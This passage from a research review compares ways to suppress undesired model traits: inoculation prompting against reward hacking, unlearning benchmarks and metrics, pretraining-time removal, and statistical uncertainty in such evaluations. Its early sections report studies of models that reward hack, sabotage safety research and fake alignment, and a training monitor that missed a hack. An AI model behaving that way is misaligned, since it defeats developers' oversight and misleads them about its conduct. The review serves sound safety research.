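The share of failed runs works best when hacking either takes over or never starts, as in Wong and colleagues' coding environment. They also trained models to answer medical questions, where the hack is to agree with the patient's wrong diagnosis, and to write biographies, where it is to add invented facts. Hacking grew gradually in both, so they also report the average rate after training. A threshold would hide much of this change. By their definition, a run with 30% hacks has failed if 25% of its answers are correct, but not if 35% are.

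Reporting both the share of failed runs and the results of the successful runs avoids most of these problems. The share matters most when a developer can't tell a failed run from a good one. A developer who can tell may discard the failures and train again, losing mainly computing time, and then the results of the successful runs matter more. The share is unreliable when there are few runs, since a method that fails 30% of the time would show no failures in about a third of experiments with three seeds.

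### Inoculation in production training

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that models that learned to hack programming tasks went on to cooperate with malicious users, sabotage safety research and pretend to be aligned. When the system prompt used in training described hacking as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, this broader misalignment fell by 75–90%, although the models still hacked.

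Attempts to reproduce this result have had mixed outcomes. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests. Over five runs per condition, models trained with an inoculation prompt were about as aligned as models that never learned to hack. Jose and Stastny also cite an earlier replication by Golechha and colleagues (2026), who found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models they tested. Jose and Stastny's environment can't measure retention, because a correct solution fails a wrong test.

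The researchers also tried to inoculate the model in advance by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The model then spoke favourably of hacking, even when challenged, but after learning to hack it became more misaligned than a model that had not been trained on the documents. An inoculation prompt during training may therefore have an effect that changing a model's stated opinions does not.

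Anthropic also uses inoculation prompting in its commercial models. Its February 2026 sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 lists the method, used "in our highest-risk settings", among several measures against reward hacking. The company had greatly increased the amount of reinforcement learning but observed no significant rise in hacking compared with earlier models, except for a moderate increase in over-eager behaviour when the model operated graphical interfaces.

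In its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic calls inoculation prompting "a backup mitigation". The main measures are checking training environments for loopholes before use and monitoring the model's attempts during training. Anthropic believes it has mitigated but not eliminated the direct effects of reward hacking. When it tested part of its monitoring system on known hacks, that part missed one because an inoculation prompt had described the behaviour as permitted.

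These reports are valuable because they concern very large models trained on many real tasks, which academic experiments can't reproduce. They also show that a leading company considers the method practical enough to use. But Anthropic used several measures against hacking at once and published no comparison with a model trained without inoculation, so the steady hacking rate could be due to better training environments. The reports also include no trade-off curves, comparisons with rival methods or repeated training runs, and a full-scale training run is probably too expensive to repeat.

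Assessments of the finished models can also miss misalignment. In a later review of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not detected misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed. It has since added tests for those behaviours, including a security exercise that the model cannot solve without breaking the rules.

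## Benchmarks for unlearning

The methods compared so far mostly act while a model is learning an undesired trait. Unlearning is applied afterwards, more often to remove knowledge than behaviours. That knowledge might be a private person's details, a copyrighted book, or the steps for making a pathogen. Unlearning benchmarks specify a model, some text to remove, and tests of what the model has lost and kept.

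### The forget set, the retain set and the retrained model

The forget set is the text whose influence the developer wants to remove. The retain set is text that the model should handle as it did before unlearning. It often covers subjects close to the forget set, because preserving only distant knowledge would be too easy a test.

The ideal baseline for an unlearned model is one trained on everything except the forget set. *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) traces this standard to early privacy research, which aimed for a model indistinguishable from one retrained from scratch on the reduced data. Retraining meets the standard by definition but is far too expensive for a large language model. One early workaround, SISA, split the data into parts and trained a separate model on each, so deleting data required retraining only the models that had seen it. SISA must be set up before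 training starts and needs a lot of storage.

Retraining a model without the forget set takes less compute if a benchmark adds that set late in training. TOFU, which Pratyush Maini and colleagues released in 2024, contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them and then apply unlearning methods to it. For reference, they also train a retain model by fine-tuning another copy of the starting model on all but 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. The authors don't exist, so the retain model can't have learned about the missing ones elsewhere.

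TOFU measures forgetting by how hard it is to tell the unlearned model from the retain model. The truth ratio for each question about a forgotten author is the average probability a model gives to several wrong answers, divided by the probability it gives to a reworded correct answer. The ratio is small when the model knows the fact and larger when it doesn't. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares the two models' ratios by finding the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. For example, if 60% of one model's ratios are below 0.5 and 40% of the other's are, the gap at that point is 0.2. The test's p-value, which TOFU calls "forget quality", is the probability of a gap at least as large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A high value is good because it means the test found no clear difference.

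A p-value is an awkward score because it depends on the number of questions, so a small forget set can make a poor method look good. If the gap between the unlearned model and the reference is 0.2, the p-value is about 0.4 on the 40 questions of the 1% task, which counts as successful forgetting, but about 0.0000002 on the 400 questions of the 10% task.

TOFU's utility score is the harmonic mean of nine numbers, which come from applying three measures of answer quality to three sets of questions. The sets cover the retained authors, real authors and general facts about the world. The harmonic mean of n numbers is n divided by the sum of their reciprocals, so a single number near zero brings the whole score close to zero.

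Comparison with a reference model can also reveal methods that remove too much. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala et al., 2025) gave eight methods 27 tuning trials each on the 10% task and scored them for forgetting, privacy and utility. The retain model scored only 0.31 for forgetting, perhaps because a model can guess parts of an answer about an author who was not in its training data. Gradient difference scored 0.97 for forgetting but 0.003 for privacy. The privacy score measures whether an attacker could tell that the model had once trained on the forget set, and gradient difference scored low because its behaviour on that data was so unlike the retain model's. SimNPO, a variant of NPO, ranked first with a forgetting score of 0.32 and full utility, but the ranking changed a great deal when the researchers combined the scores differently.

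### Dangerous knowledge has no reference model

The best-known benchmark for unlearning dangerous capabilities is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), also from 2024, a set of four-option questions on biosecurity, chemistry and cybersecurity. Models learn the relevant facts during ordinary pretraining, from text scattered through a very large corpus. Dorna and colleagues call such tasks open-ended because they have no defined forget corpus. No retrained model exists to serve as the reference, since building one would require finding all the relevant text and pretraining the model again without it.

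Researchers therefore use substitutes. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses biosecurity texts as the forget set and general Wikipedia text as the retain set. The natural accuracy target of 25%, the score from guessing, may be too low, because a model that had never read anything hazardous might still answer some questions from ordinary biology. If such a model would score 35%, pushing an unlearned model down to 25% would damage legitimate knowledge.

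Fan and colleagues prefer WMDP for studying the removal of capabilities. TOFU and some other benchmarks first fine-tune the model on the forget set, and this step alone made models noticeably worse at following instructions. Tests of general ability then start from a model that was already impaired before unlearning.

A different problem with multiple-choice questions is that a model can pick the right letter without being able to write a sensible answer. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) report that a small Llama model scored 57.5% on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge after unlearning with gradient difference, against 59.6% before. But when an LLM judge compared its written replies with the original model's, its win rate was 0.22, where 0.5 would mean equal quality. Many of its replies repeated a single token.

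### Two ways to make a model forget

Most unlearning methods minimise a sum of two terms:

L = L_forget + λ · L_retain

The retain term is often the ordinary loss on the retain set or a KL penalty against the original model, and λ sets the trade-off.

One family of methods raises the loss on the forget set. The simplest, gradient ascent, uses L_forget = log p, where p is the probability of the unwanted answer. This term has no lower limit, so training keeps changing the weights long after the model has stopped giving the answer. Gradient difference adds a retain term to hold the damage back. NPO changes the forget term instead:

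L_forget = (2/β) · log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

Here p₀ is the original model's probability for the same answer, and β controls how quickly the push to reduce log p weakens as p falls. With β = 1, this push has strength 1 at the start, 0.18 once p has fallen to a tenth of its original value, and 0.02 at a hundredth. With gradient ascent, it stays at 1.

The other family disrupts the model's internal representations. The most widely used example is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU):

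L_forget = ‖h(x) − c·u‖²

h(x) is the model's activation vector at a chosen layer while it reads forget text x, u is a random vector, and c sets its size. When the forbidden subject comes up, later layers receive something close to noise. RMU's retain term keeps the activations on retain text near their original values.

Fan and colleagues found that loss-raising methods were generally harder to undo by retraining on part of the forget set, while representation methods held up better after fine-tuning on an unrelated task.

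Another option is to train the model to decline. Singh and colleagues' method, JensUn, uses "No idea" as its target and measures the distance to it with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which, unlike KL, has an upper limit. If the original model gives the first refusal token a probability of 0.001, the size of the gradient on the logits is about 2 under KL and 0.007 under JensUn. JensUn therefore starts with small unlearning updates, before the retain term has had any effect.

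Unlearning can still damage the abilities a model is meant to retain. In *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) used four existing methods, including gradient ascent and NPO, to make a model forget copyrighted code. Forget quality reached about 90%, but the model's usefulness for programming fell by more than 60%. Some of the resulting models refused to write code or produced only line breaks. Code may be unusually fragile because one wrong token can break a program.

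### Knowledge that simple tests miss

A model may fail a benchmark question but still answer a paraphrase of it. Singh and colleagues built a data set of 100 forget questions and 500 retain questions on minor historical subjects, such as the Cod Wars and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa. They wrote 15 paraphrases of each forget question, and also asked each paraphrase after three unrelated question-answer pairs. They counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed every version.

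For unlearned models, this worst-case score was up to 43 points higher than the score on the original wording, and for the model before unlearning it was 31 points higher. On RWKU, an existing benchmark about famous people, nine paraphrases raised the accuracy of unlearned models by 6 to 28 points.

Some of the increase could be luck. A model with a 2% chance of guessing the answer each time would get at least one of 30 versions of a question right 45% of the time, if the guesses were independent. Singh and colleagues limited this by asking for specific names, dates and places, but a model that had never learned the facts would be a better control.

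Brief retraining is a harsher test. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned models on either unrelated text or the retain set, neither of which contained the forgotten facts. The table shows worst-case accuracy on the forget set, in per cent. The original model scored 76%. KL-Div is a baseline that uses KL divergence.

| Method | After unlearning | After fine-tuning on unrelated text | After fine-tuning on the retain set |
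|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 2 | 51 | 53 |
| KL-Div | 1 | 40 | 51 |
| RMU | 12 | 14 | 24 |
| JensUn | 0 | 3 | 23 |
| JensUn, twice as many steps | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Gradient difference seemed to remove almost all the targeted facts, but further training on unrelated text restored two thirds of the original accuracy, so the facts must still have been in the weights. RMU looked worse at first but was much more stable. JensUn needed the longer unlearning run to withstand training on the retain set. All these models had at most 8 billion parameters.

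Any model learns the facts in the forget set when retrained on them, so a higher score afterwards does not by itself show that unlearning failed. Dorna and colleagues therefore compare how quickly the unlearned model and the retain model learn these facts. If the retain model's score rises by 0.2 and the unlearned model's by 0.4, the ratio is 0.5, which suggests that the unlearned model had kept some of the knowledge.

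To test the metrics themselves, they trained 30 models on the forget facts in varied formats and 30 without those facts, then calculated how reliably each of 12 metrics separated the two groups. On this measure of faithfulness, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, ROUGE, which counts the words an answer shares with the correct one, scored 0.79, and the truth ratio scored 0.95. They then took about 400 unlearned models and checked whether each metric's result held after retraining on the forget set and after reducing the precision of the weights. The truth ratio scored only 0.43 for retraining, so a model can pass TOFU's test and still relearn the facts suspiciously fast.

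Extraction strength did best overall. Wang and colleagues chose this memory score, used in the earlier comparison of gradient difference and NPO, after checking how well scores before an attack predicted scores after it. The score is 1 − k/n, where n is the number of tokens in the answer and k is the number the model must be given before it completes the rest exactly. A model that needs 5 of 20 tokens scores 0.75.

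The choice of metric may not carry over to other kinds of model. *Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise for models that handle images and text. BLEU, another measure of word overlap, had the best combined score, while the KS test was the most faithful but less robust. Researchers also continue to propose new metrics. *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (Miao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the KS test to the model's confidence on only the core tokens of an answer, after correcting that confidence with a validation set.

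### Scores for comparing unlearning methods

Besides general summary scores such as hypervolume, unlearning researchers have their own, including Norm-AUC, which is for comparing curves that start at different points. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* compares models that learned the same facts from one description or from several paraphrases. Before unlearning, the Llama 2 models gave correct completions in unseen wordings an average probability of 0.47 when trained on one description and 0.68 when trained on several paraphrases. Norm-AUC divides each score by its value before unlearning, so that both curves start at (1, 1). It is the area under the curve of retain score (vertical axis) against remaining forget score (horizontal axis). If both scores fall at the same rate, the area is 0.5.

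Curves with different shapes can have the same area. Suppose one runs in straight lines from (1, 1) through (0.2, 0.8) to (0, 0), and another from (1, 1) through (0.4, 1) to (0, 0). Both have a Norm-AUC of 0.8. When 20% of the unwanted knowledge remains, the first method retains 80% of the knowledge meant to be kept and the second retains 50%. When 40% remains, the second method is better, retaining 100% compared with 85%.

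Small denominators are a problem here too. Before unlearning, the models gave unseen wordings of the TOFU facts a probability of only 0.12 to 0.16, so normalising by this probability multiplies any measurement error by six to eight.

For a single result, researchers can use fractions of the original scores. Let F be the score on the forget set and R the score on the retain set:

fractional forget quality = (F_before − F_after) / F_before

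retain degradation = (R_before − R_after) / R_before

The difference between them is 1 for perfect unlearning and 0 when the model loses equal shares of both. Unlike the normalised scores in earlier sections, this measure needs no reference model, but it treats zero as the right final score on the forget data even when a model trained without that data would score higher.

In its simplest form, the Pareto Dominance Ratio is the share of rival results that a method's result dominates. It does not require a fixed weighting of forgetting against retention. The table applies both scores to Singh and colleagues' results for Llama 3.2 3B on their own data set, with fractions calculated before rounding. The last column compares the model's general replies with the original's.

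| Method | Forget quality | Retain degradation | Difference | Rivals dominated | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JensUn | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 6 of 7 | 0.48 |
| KL-Div | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.84 | 3 of 7 | 0.36 |
| RMU | 0.84 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 2 of 7 | 0.37 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.22 | 0.75 | 1 of 7 | 0.22 |
| NPO | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0 of 7 | 0.27 |
| DPO | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 1 of 7 | 0.42 |
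| SimNPO | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0 of 7 | 0.10 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0 of 7 | 0.00 |

KL-Div dominates more rivals than RMU does, even though JensUn dominates KL-Div and nothing dominates RMU. The share of rivals a method dominates, like its place on the Pareto frontier, depends on which rivals are compared. Without NPO and gradient difference, KL-Div would dominate one of five rivals and RMU two of five, which reverses their order.

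Neither score measures the quality of general replies, on which DPO came second. Both scores also change if researchers measure forgetting after the retraining test. Retraining on unrelated text lowers the forget quality of gradient difference from 0.97 to 0.33, but lowers RMU's only from 0.84 to 0.82.

Wang and colleagues calibrate methods by using the weight mixing described earlier to bring them all to the same retention, then compare how much of the forget set remains. Suppose the original model scores 0.80 on both the forget and retain sets. Method A lowers these scores to 0.02 and 0.40, and method B lowers them to 0.30 and 0.75, so A removes more before calibration. If scores change linearly as the weights mix, restoring both methods to a retain score of 0.76 raises A's forget score to 0.72 but B's only to 0.40. Wang and colleagues saw a similar reversal, with gradient ascent removing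 more than NPO before calibration and NPO doing better after it.

The calibration equalises only measured retention, so two models with the same extraction strength on the retain set may still differ in how well they write.

### Removal built into pretraining

Since knowledge is hard to remove after training, some researchers prepare for its removal during pretraining. The obvious method is to filter the unwanted text out of the data. With perfect labels, this would produce the retrained reference model. In practice, classifiers miss some unwanted text and discard some useful text.

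*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) presents selective gradient masking (SGTM), a form of gradient routing that reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. Only the reserved part learns from text labelled as unwanted. Text labelled as safe passes through the model with that part switched off, so the rest learns to work without it. Unlabelled text trains the whole network. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

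The researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and reserved part of the model for biology. They compared this with two ways of filtering the training data: a weak filter that removed only articles classified as biology, and a strict one that also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. They measured forgetting by the loss on biology articles, where a higher loss means less knowledge. Before measuring the loss, they adjusted each model's general preference for particular tokens, because a model can have a very high loss just from giving a few common words almost no probability.

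SGTM performed worse on biology than either filtered model at any given loss on general subjects. Its final model also performed worse on biology than both. On the neighbouring sciences, it performed worse than the weakly filtered model but better than the strictly filtered one. The filtered models ended with better general knowledge because they used the whole training budget on other subjects. SGTM slowed general learning by the equivalent of 5% or 6% of the compute.

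SGTM's removal was also hard to reverse by retraining. When retrained on a mixture of biology and other text, the SGTM model needed 92 million biology tokens to reach the biology loss of an ordinary model, as did the strictly filtered model. The weakly filtered model needed 85 million, and a model unlearned with RMU needed 13 million.

SGTM's main advantage is its tolerance of missing labels. In a smaller experiment, a model was trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. When a fifth of the Spanish text (about 144 million tokens) was unlabelled, the final model retained as much knowledge of Spanish as an ordinary model would have gained from about 965,000 tokens. In effect, less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish leaked into the remaining weights, whereas all of it would have with filtering. The leakage shrank as models grew from 8 million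 to 64 million parameters, though 64 million is still tiny by current standards.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extends the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small module to every layer for each restricted subject. Text on a restricted subject always updates that subject's module but updates the shared weights only part of the time. A company could then switch the virology modules on for a vetted laboratory and off for everyone else.

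One measure of unlearning is the compute ratio, which compares a model with a baseline trained on all the data. The ratio is the fraction of the baseline's training needed to reach the model's loss. If the baseline ended with a virology loss of 2.0 and had reached 2.2 halfway through training, a model with a virology loss of 2.2 scores 0.5. The ideal score is at least 1 for subjects to keep and 0 for subjects to remove.

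On children's stories with four removable topics, GRAM scored 0.95 on retained topics and models trained separately on filtered data scored 0.96. On one removed topic, GRAM scored 0.61 and the filtered model 0.65. The scores on the removed topic are far from zero because a model can predict most of a story from general English alone, so the filtered model's score is a more realistic target than zero.

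A larger experiment used an 800-million-parameter model and four restricted subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM roughly matched filtering on general, retained and removed subjects with a fifth of the training compute. LoRA adapters on top of a filtered model did about as well when used one at a time, but worse when several were active together. MaxEnt, an ordinary unlearning method, looked successful at first, but fine-tuning the model on 512 passages from each removed subject undid most of the removal.

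When half the training data had no labels, filtering and LoRA both scored 0.85 on removed subjects and GRAM scored 0.60. Filtering is therefore the best standard for removal only when the labels are good. However, the labels were missing at random, and a real classifier's errors may not be random.

From 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the gap between retained and removed subjects widened for filtering, LoRA and GRAM. The two largest sizes had one run each, and GRAM's retention at 5 billion did not fit the trend. Roland and colleagues point out in their summary on Anthropic's research blog that larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms, and only fall further behind a baseline of their own size. The compute ratio does not show this absolute improvement, which matters for safety. The researchers don't yet know whether the separation survives instruction tuning,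 and Anthropic has not applied the method to its production models.

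## How certain the reported improvements are

If researchers repeated one of these experiments from the beginning, the scores would change. The model would sample different answers to the test questions, and a judge might score some of them differently. Training with a new seed would produce a slightly different model. The researchers might also write different questions or choose different models and traits.

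Papers usually express the uncertainty in a reported improvement as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repetitions. The interval accounts only for the factors that the procedure lets vary. A standard checklist for machine learning papers, reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), therefore includes instructions for authors to state those factors and how they calculated the interval.

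Several of the studies here use the bootstrap to estimate uncertainty. It draws a new data set of the same size from the measured one, with replacement, so some measurements can appear several times and others not at all. It recalculates the score for each of thousands of such draws and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. This range covers variation in whatever is redrawn, such as answers or training runs with different seeds.

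| Result | What the error bars let vary | What they hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Riché and colleagues, emergent misalignment in one setup | Answers | Questions and the single training run |
| Riché and colleagues, average over setups | Setups (nine) | The single training run in each setup |
| *Don't Inoculate Everything* | Seeds (three) and questions, plus answers for misalignment rates | Setups (six) |
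| Ward and colleagues, Countdown-Code | Seeds (three for the baselines, eight for GRAFT) | The environment |
| Ward and colleagues, fine-tuning | Test tasks (99) | The single training run |

None of these error bars allows for a judge that makes the same mistake every time.

### Many answers to few questions

To measure emergent misalignment, Riché and colleagues sample ten answers to each of 48 questions, and they acknowledge that their intervals treat the 480 answers as independent. Some questions invite bad answers much more than others, so answers to the same question tend to resemble each other, and a tenth answer to one question adds less information than a first answer to a new one.

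If ρ is the correlation between answers to the same question and m is the number of answers per question, then n answers are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.3, the 480 answers are worth 480 / 3.7, or about 130. At a misalignment rate of 20%, the margin of the 95% interval grows from 3.6 to 6.9 percentage points.

The value of 0.3 is a plausible assumption. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example in which the chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, which implies a correlation of one third. He also examined real tests in which questions come in groups, such as several about the same passage of text. Allowing for the grouping made the standard error 1.1 times as large on one reading test and 3.05 times as large on another.

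The table shows what different designs would achieve at the same rate of 20% and the same correlation of 0.3.

| Design | Total answers | Effective sample | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 questions, 10 answers each | 480 | 130 | 6.9 |
| 48 questions, 40 answers each | 1,920 | 151 | 6.4 |
| 96 questions, 5 answers each | 480 | 218 | 5.3 |

Quadrupling the number of answers per question barely reduces the uncertainty, while doubling the number of questions reduces it a good deal, even with the same total number of answers. Riché and colleagues use 40 answers per question in their leakage tests. Their paper indicates that they too treat the answers as independent, and if so, their intervals understate the uncertainty even more.

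Miller recommends averaging the answers to each question and then computing the standard error from the question averages, here 48 of them. The resulting wider interval is usually the relevant one, because the questions are meant as a sample of what users might ask. A researcher who cared only about these 48 questions could ignore the variation between them, and the margin would be about 3.0 points.

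Clustering also makes the problem of small denominators worse. In the earlier example, where ordinary training raised the undesired trait from 2% to 8% and a method scored 5%, the same correlation increases the standard error from 1 point to about 1.9 points, nearly a third of the 6-point gap between the two reference models.

Miller advises against setting the sampling temperature to zero to remove the variation between answers. At temperature zero, the model always gives its most probable answer. A model that otherwise misbehaves on a question 30% of the time might then never misbehave on it, and the test would measure a different quantity.

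### Errors the judge makes

A judge can be inconsistent or biased. Repeated scoring shows how inconsistent it is. Averaging its possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, as Riché and colleagues do, removes most of this inconsistency, but neither step removes bias.

The judge in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* caught about 85% of misaligned answers and wrongly flagged about 1% of the others. If such a judge flags 20% of a model's answers, the true rate is about

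(0.20 − 0.01) / (0.85 − 0.01) = 22.6%

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) develops a correction for this bias and a confidence interval for the corrected result. Dividing by 0.84 widens the interval by about a fifth, and uncertainty about the judge's accuracy widens it further.

A bias that affects every method equally would preserve their ranking. But a method might remove blatant misbehaviour and leave subtler kinds, which the judge misses more often. Suppose method A has a true misalignment rate of 10% and the judge catches 85% of its bad answers, while method B has a true rate of 12% and the judge catches only 60%. If the judge also wrongly flags 1% of good answers from both methods, the measured rates are 9.4% for A and 8.1% for B, so the worse method appears better. Sampling more answers would make researchers more confident in this ranking without correcting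 it.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against assuming that a judge is equally accurate on every model. It recommends reporting the difference in the judge's accuracy between the models, with a confidence interval, and warns that even a modest remaining bias can make the wrong model appear better when two models are nearly tied.

### How many training runs

Testing a trained model on more questions doesn't show how another training run would have turned out. If R is the number of runs, Q the number of questions and K the number of answers per question in each run, the squared standard error of a method's average is roughly

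s²(run)/R + s²(question)/Q + s²(answer)/(R · Q · K)

where each s² is the variance from that source. Take the same 48 questions with ten answers each, and suppose that results differ between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points. With one run, the standard error is 6.1 points and the margin of the 95% interval about 12, compared with the 3.6 that comes from treating the answers as independent. Sampling ten times as many answers lowers the standard error only to 5.9 points. Training three models instead of one lowers it to 4.4.

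The 5-point figure is invented, and the real variation between runs depends on the experiment. Azarbal and colleagues found little variation between runs when they trained a model on bad medical advice, but wide intervals over six seeds in their arithmetic experiment. Researchers who use one seed therefore can't take an estimate of this variation from a study with different data. Riché and colleagues used one seed throughout, so readers could not detect a lucky run from the intervals for their individual setups.

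Three runs give a poor estimate of how much runs vary. Ward and colleagues plot one standard error on each side of the mean. If results follow a bell curve, a bar like this contains the true mean about 58% of the time with three runs and 65% with eight. A 95% interval would be 4.3 times as wide for the baselines, which have three runs, and 2.4 times as wide for GRAFT, which has eight. The bell curve assumption is doubtful here, because two of the three runs without any intervention collapsed and the third did not.

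The bootstrap has a related weakness with three runs, where it understates the standard error due to seeds by nearly a fifth on average. One in nine resamples contains the same run three times. Agarwal and colleagues tested the bootstrap on Atari games by training one program 200 times and checking how often intervals from smaller groups of runs contained the right value. Intervals from three runs were too narrow, but ten runs per game gave good intervals for an average over 26 games. *Don't Inoculate Everything* uses three seeds in each of six setups, so its intervals are also probably somewhat too narrow, although they cover more sources of variation than most.

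Using the same fixed seeds in every study would make results easier to reproduce, but wouldn't show whether a method works with other seeds. Agarwal and colleagues add that a given seed may suit one method better than another.

### A small number of setups

Riché and colleagues compute the intervals on their averages by resampling the nine setups, so the intervals show how much the average might change with other setups of the same kind. They also reflect some of the luck of individual training runs, because that luck is already part of each setup's score. *Don't Inoculate Everything* keeps its six setups fixed and resamples seeds and questions, so its intervals show how much the average might change if someone repeated the study with the same six pairs of traits. The first kind of interval matters more to a developer whose task isn't among those tested.

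Partly for this reason, the intervals in the nine-setup study are so wide that Riché and colleagues call the size of their improvement uncertain. Intervals that held the setups fixed might have been much narrower, but they would have supported a claim about those nine setups only.

The sign test is a simple check on how much a few setups can show. It counts the setups in which one method beats another and asks how often a fair coin would give a result at least as lopsided in either direction. For nine setups:

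| Setups won | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| 9 of 9 | 0.004 |
| 8 of 9 | 0.04 |
| 7 of 9 | 0.18 |
| 6 of 9 | 0.51 |

A result is conventionally called significant if its p-value is below 0.05. With fewer than six setups, a method can't reach that standard even if it wins in all of them. The stratified method leaked less than ordinary inoculation prompting in all six of its setups, which gives a p-value of 0.03. It also had lower rates of emergent misalignment in all three setups where they were measured, but with only three setups the p-value is 0.25.

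The test ignores the size of each win, so a method could win eight setups narrowly and lose the ninth badly. It also assumes that the setups are independent, but two of the nine use training data from the same source. A method that does well on one of these two will probably do well on the other, so the nine setups provide less evidence than nine independent ones would.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting the size of the improvement with its interval instead of using a significance threshold. They also propose the probability of improvement, which is the chance that a run of one method beats a run of another on a randomly chosen task. They found that this probability was only 50–70% for a number of published improvements on a set of 16 game-like tasks. One method that was reported to beat another had a 40–50% chance of doing so.

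### Comparing differences instead of intervals

Checking whether two methods' intervals overlap, as readers often do, wastes information when both methods ran on the same setups. In the invented example below, some setups are hard for both methods and others are easy for both. The numbers are combined scores, and higher is better.

| Setup | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
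| Method A | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| Method B | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Difference | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | −0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The interval for the average difference between A and B runs from 0.04 to 0.14, which is good evidence that A is better. The separate 95% intervals, 0.32 to 0.76 for A and 0.23 to 0.67 for B, overlap over most of their range, but their width mostly reflects differences between setups, which affect both methods alike.

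Riché and colleagues plot a separate interval for each method, so the overlap in their plot of averages is weak evidence for or against a difference between methods. Intervals on the paired differences between the adapters and inoculation prompting might show a clear advantage or none, because the methods' relative results varied a lot between setups and pairing removes only the variation that the methods share.

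The same approach works within a setup, because every model answers the same questions. The variance of the difference between two averages is

variance(A) + variance(B) − 2 · covariance(A, B)

and the last term is larger when the models find the same questions hard. If the two averages have the same variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. Models that start from the same weights and train on the same data may well be more similar than that.

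*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) divides the noise in a comparison into data noise, from the choice of questions, and prediction noise, from the randomness of the answers. After pairing, prediction noise was typically larger. Collecting more answers per question can therefore help more when comparing two methods than when scoring a single model.

Even with pairing, a 48-question test can detect only large differences. Miller gives a formula for the smallest difference that a test would detect 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level. With 48 questions, that difference is about 11 points for two models with misalignment rates near 20%, assuming ten answers per question, the same within-question correlation of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.5 between the models. By the same formula, detecting a 3-point difference would take about 730 questions, assuming next-token probabilities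 instead of sampled answers, scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the same correlation between the models.

### Picking the best variant after seeing the scores

When researchers try several versions of a method and report the one with the highest score, part of that score is luck. Suppose three versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of 0.05. On average, the highest of the three scores will be about 0.04 above the true value, and the highest of ten would be about 0.08 above it.

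In the nine-setup study, this luck helped the competing methods but not the plain inoculation adapter, which is why Riché and colleagues call their comparison conservative. They chose variants using the same test scores that they then averaged. If the variants were equally good and had the invented standard error above, picking the best of three in four setups would raise the nine-setup averages of inoculation prompting and preventative steering by about 0.02 each. Picking the best of three strengths in all nine setups would raise the KL penalty's average by about 0.04. The penalty's last place is one of the study's more secure results because it came last despite gaining the most from this luck.

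Not all tuning creates this bias. Riché and colleagues also chose one inoculation prompt from ten rewordings, but they based the choice on how much misbehaviour each drew from the model before training. Ward and colleagues chose the strength of the reward penalty using only the training reward and the hacks that the monitor could detect, then reported the rate of all hacks. A real developer would have this information, so the final score remained a fair test. For other baselines, such as gradient ascent, they reported the best result from several settings, which may slightly overstate how well those baselines perform.

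Reporting a maximum can distort comparisons even when there are no separate variants to choose from. Agarwal and colleagues found that some studies of game-playing programs reported the best score reached at any point in training, while others reported the score at the end. One program, CURL, appeared to beat an older one, DER, when the two were scored by these different rules. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's rule, DER's results were far above those reported for CURL.

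Researchers can correct for this by choosing a variant on one set of data and reporting its score on another. For example, they could choose a variant using 24 of the 48 questions, report its score on the other 24, then swap the halves and average the two results, so that every question counts towards the reported score. This removes the effect of luck on particular questions and answers, but a model from a lucky training run will still score well on both halves. To remove that luck too, researchers would need to retrain the chosen variant with a new seed.

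Another option is to choose the variant using eight setups and test it on the ninth, repeating this until each setup has been the test case once. This would also measure how well a setting works on a task it wasn't tuned for, which is what a developer with a new task needs to know.

### Uncertainty around a frontier

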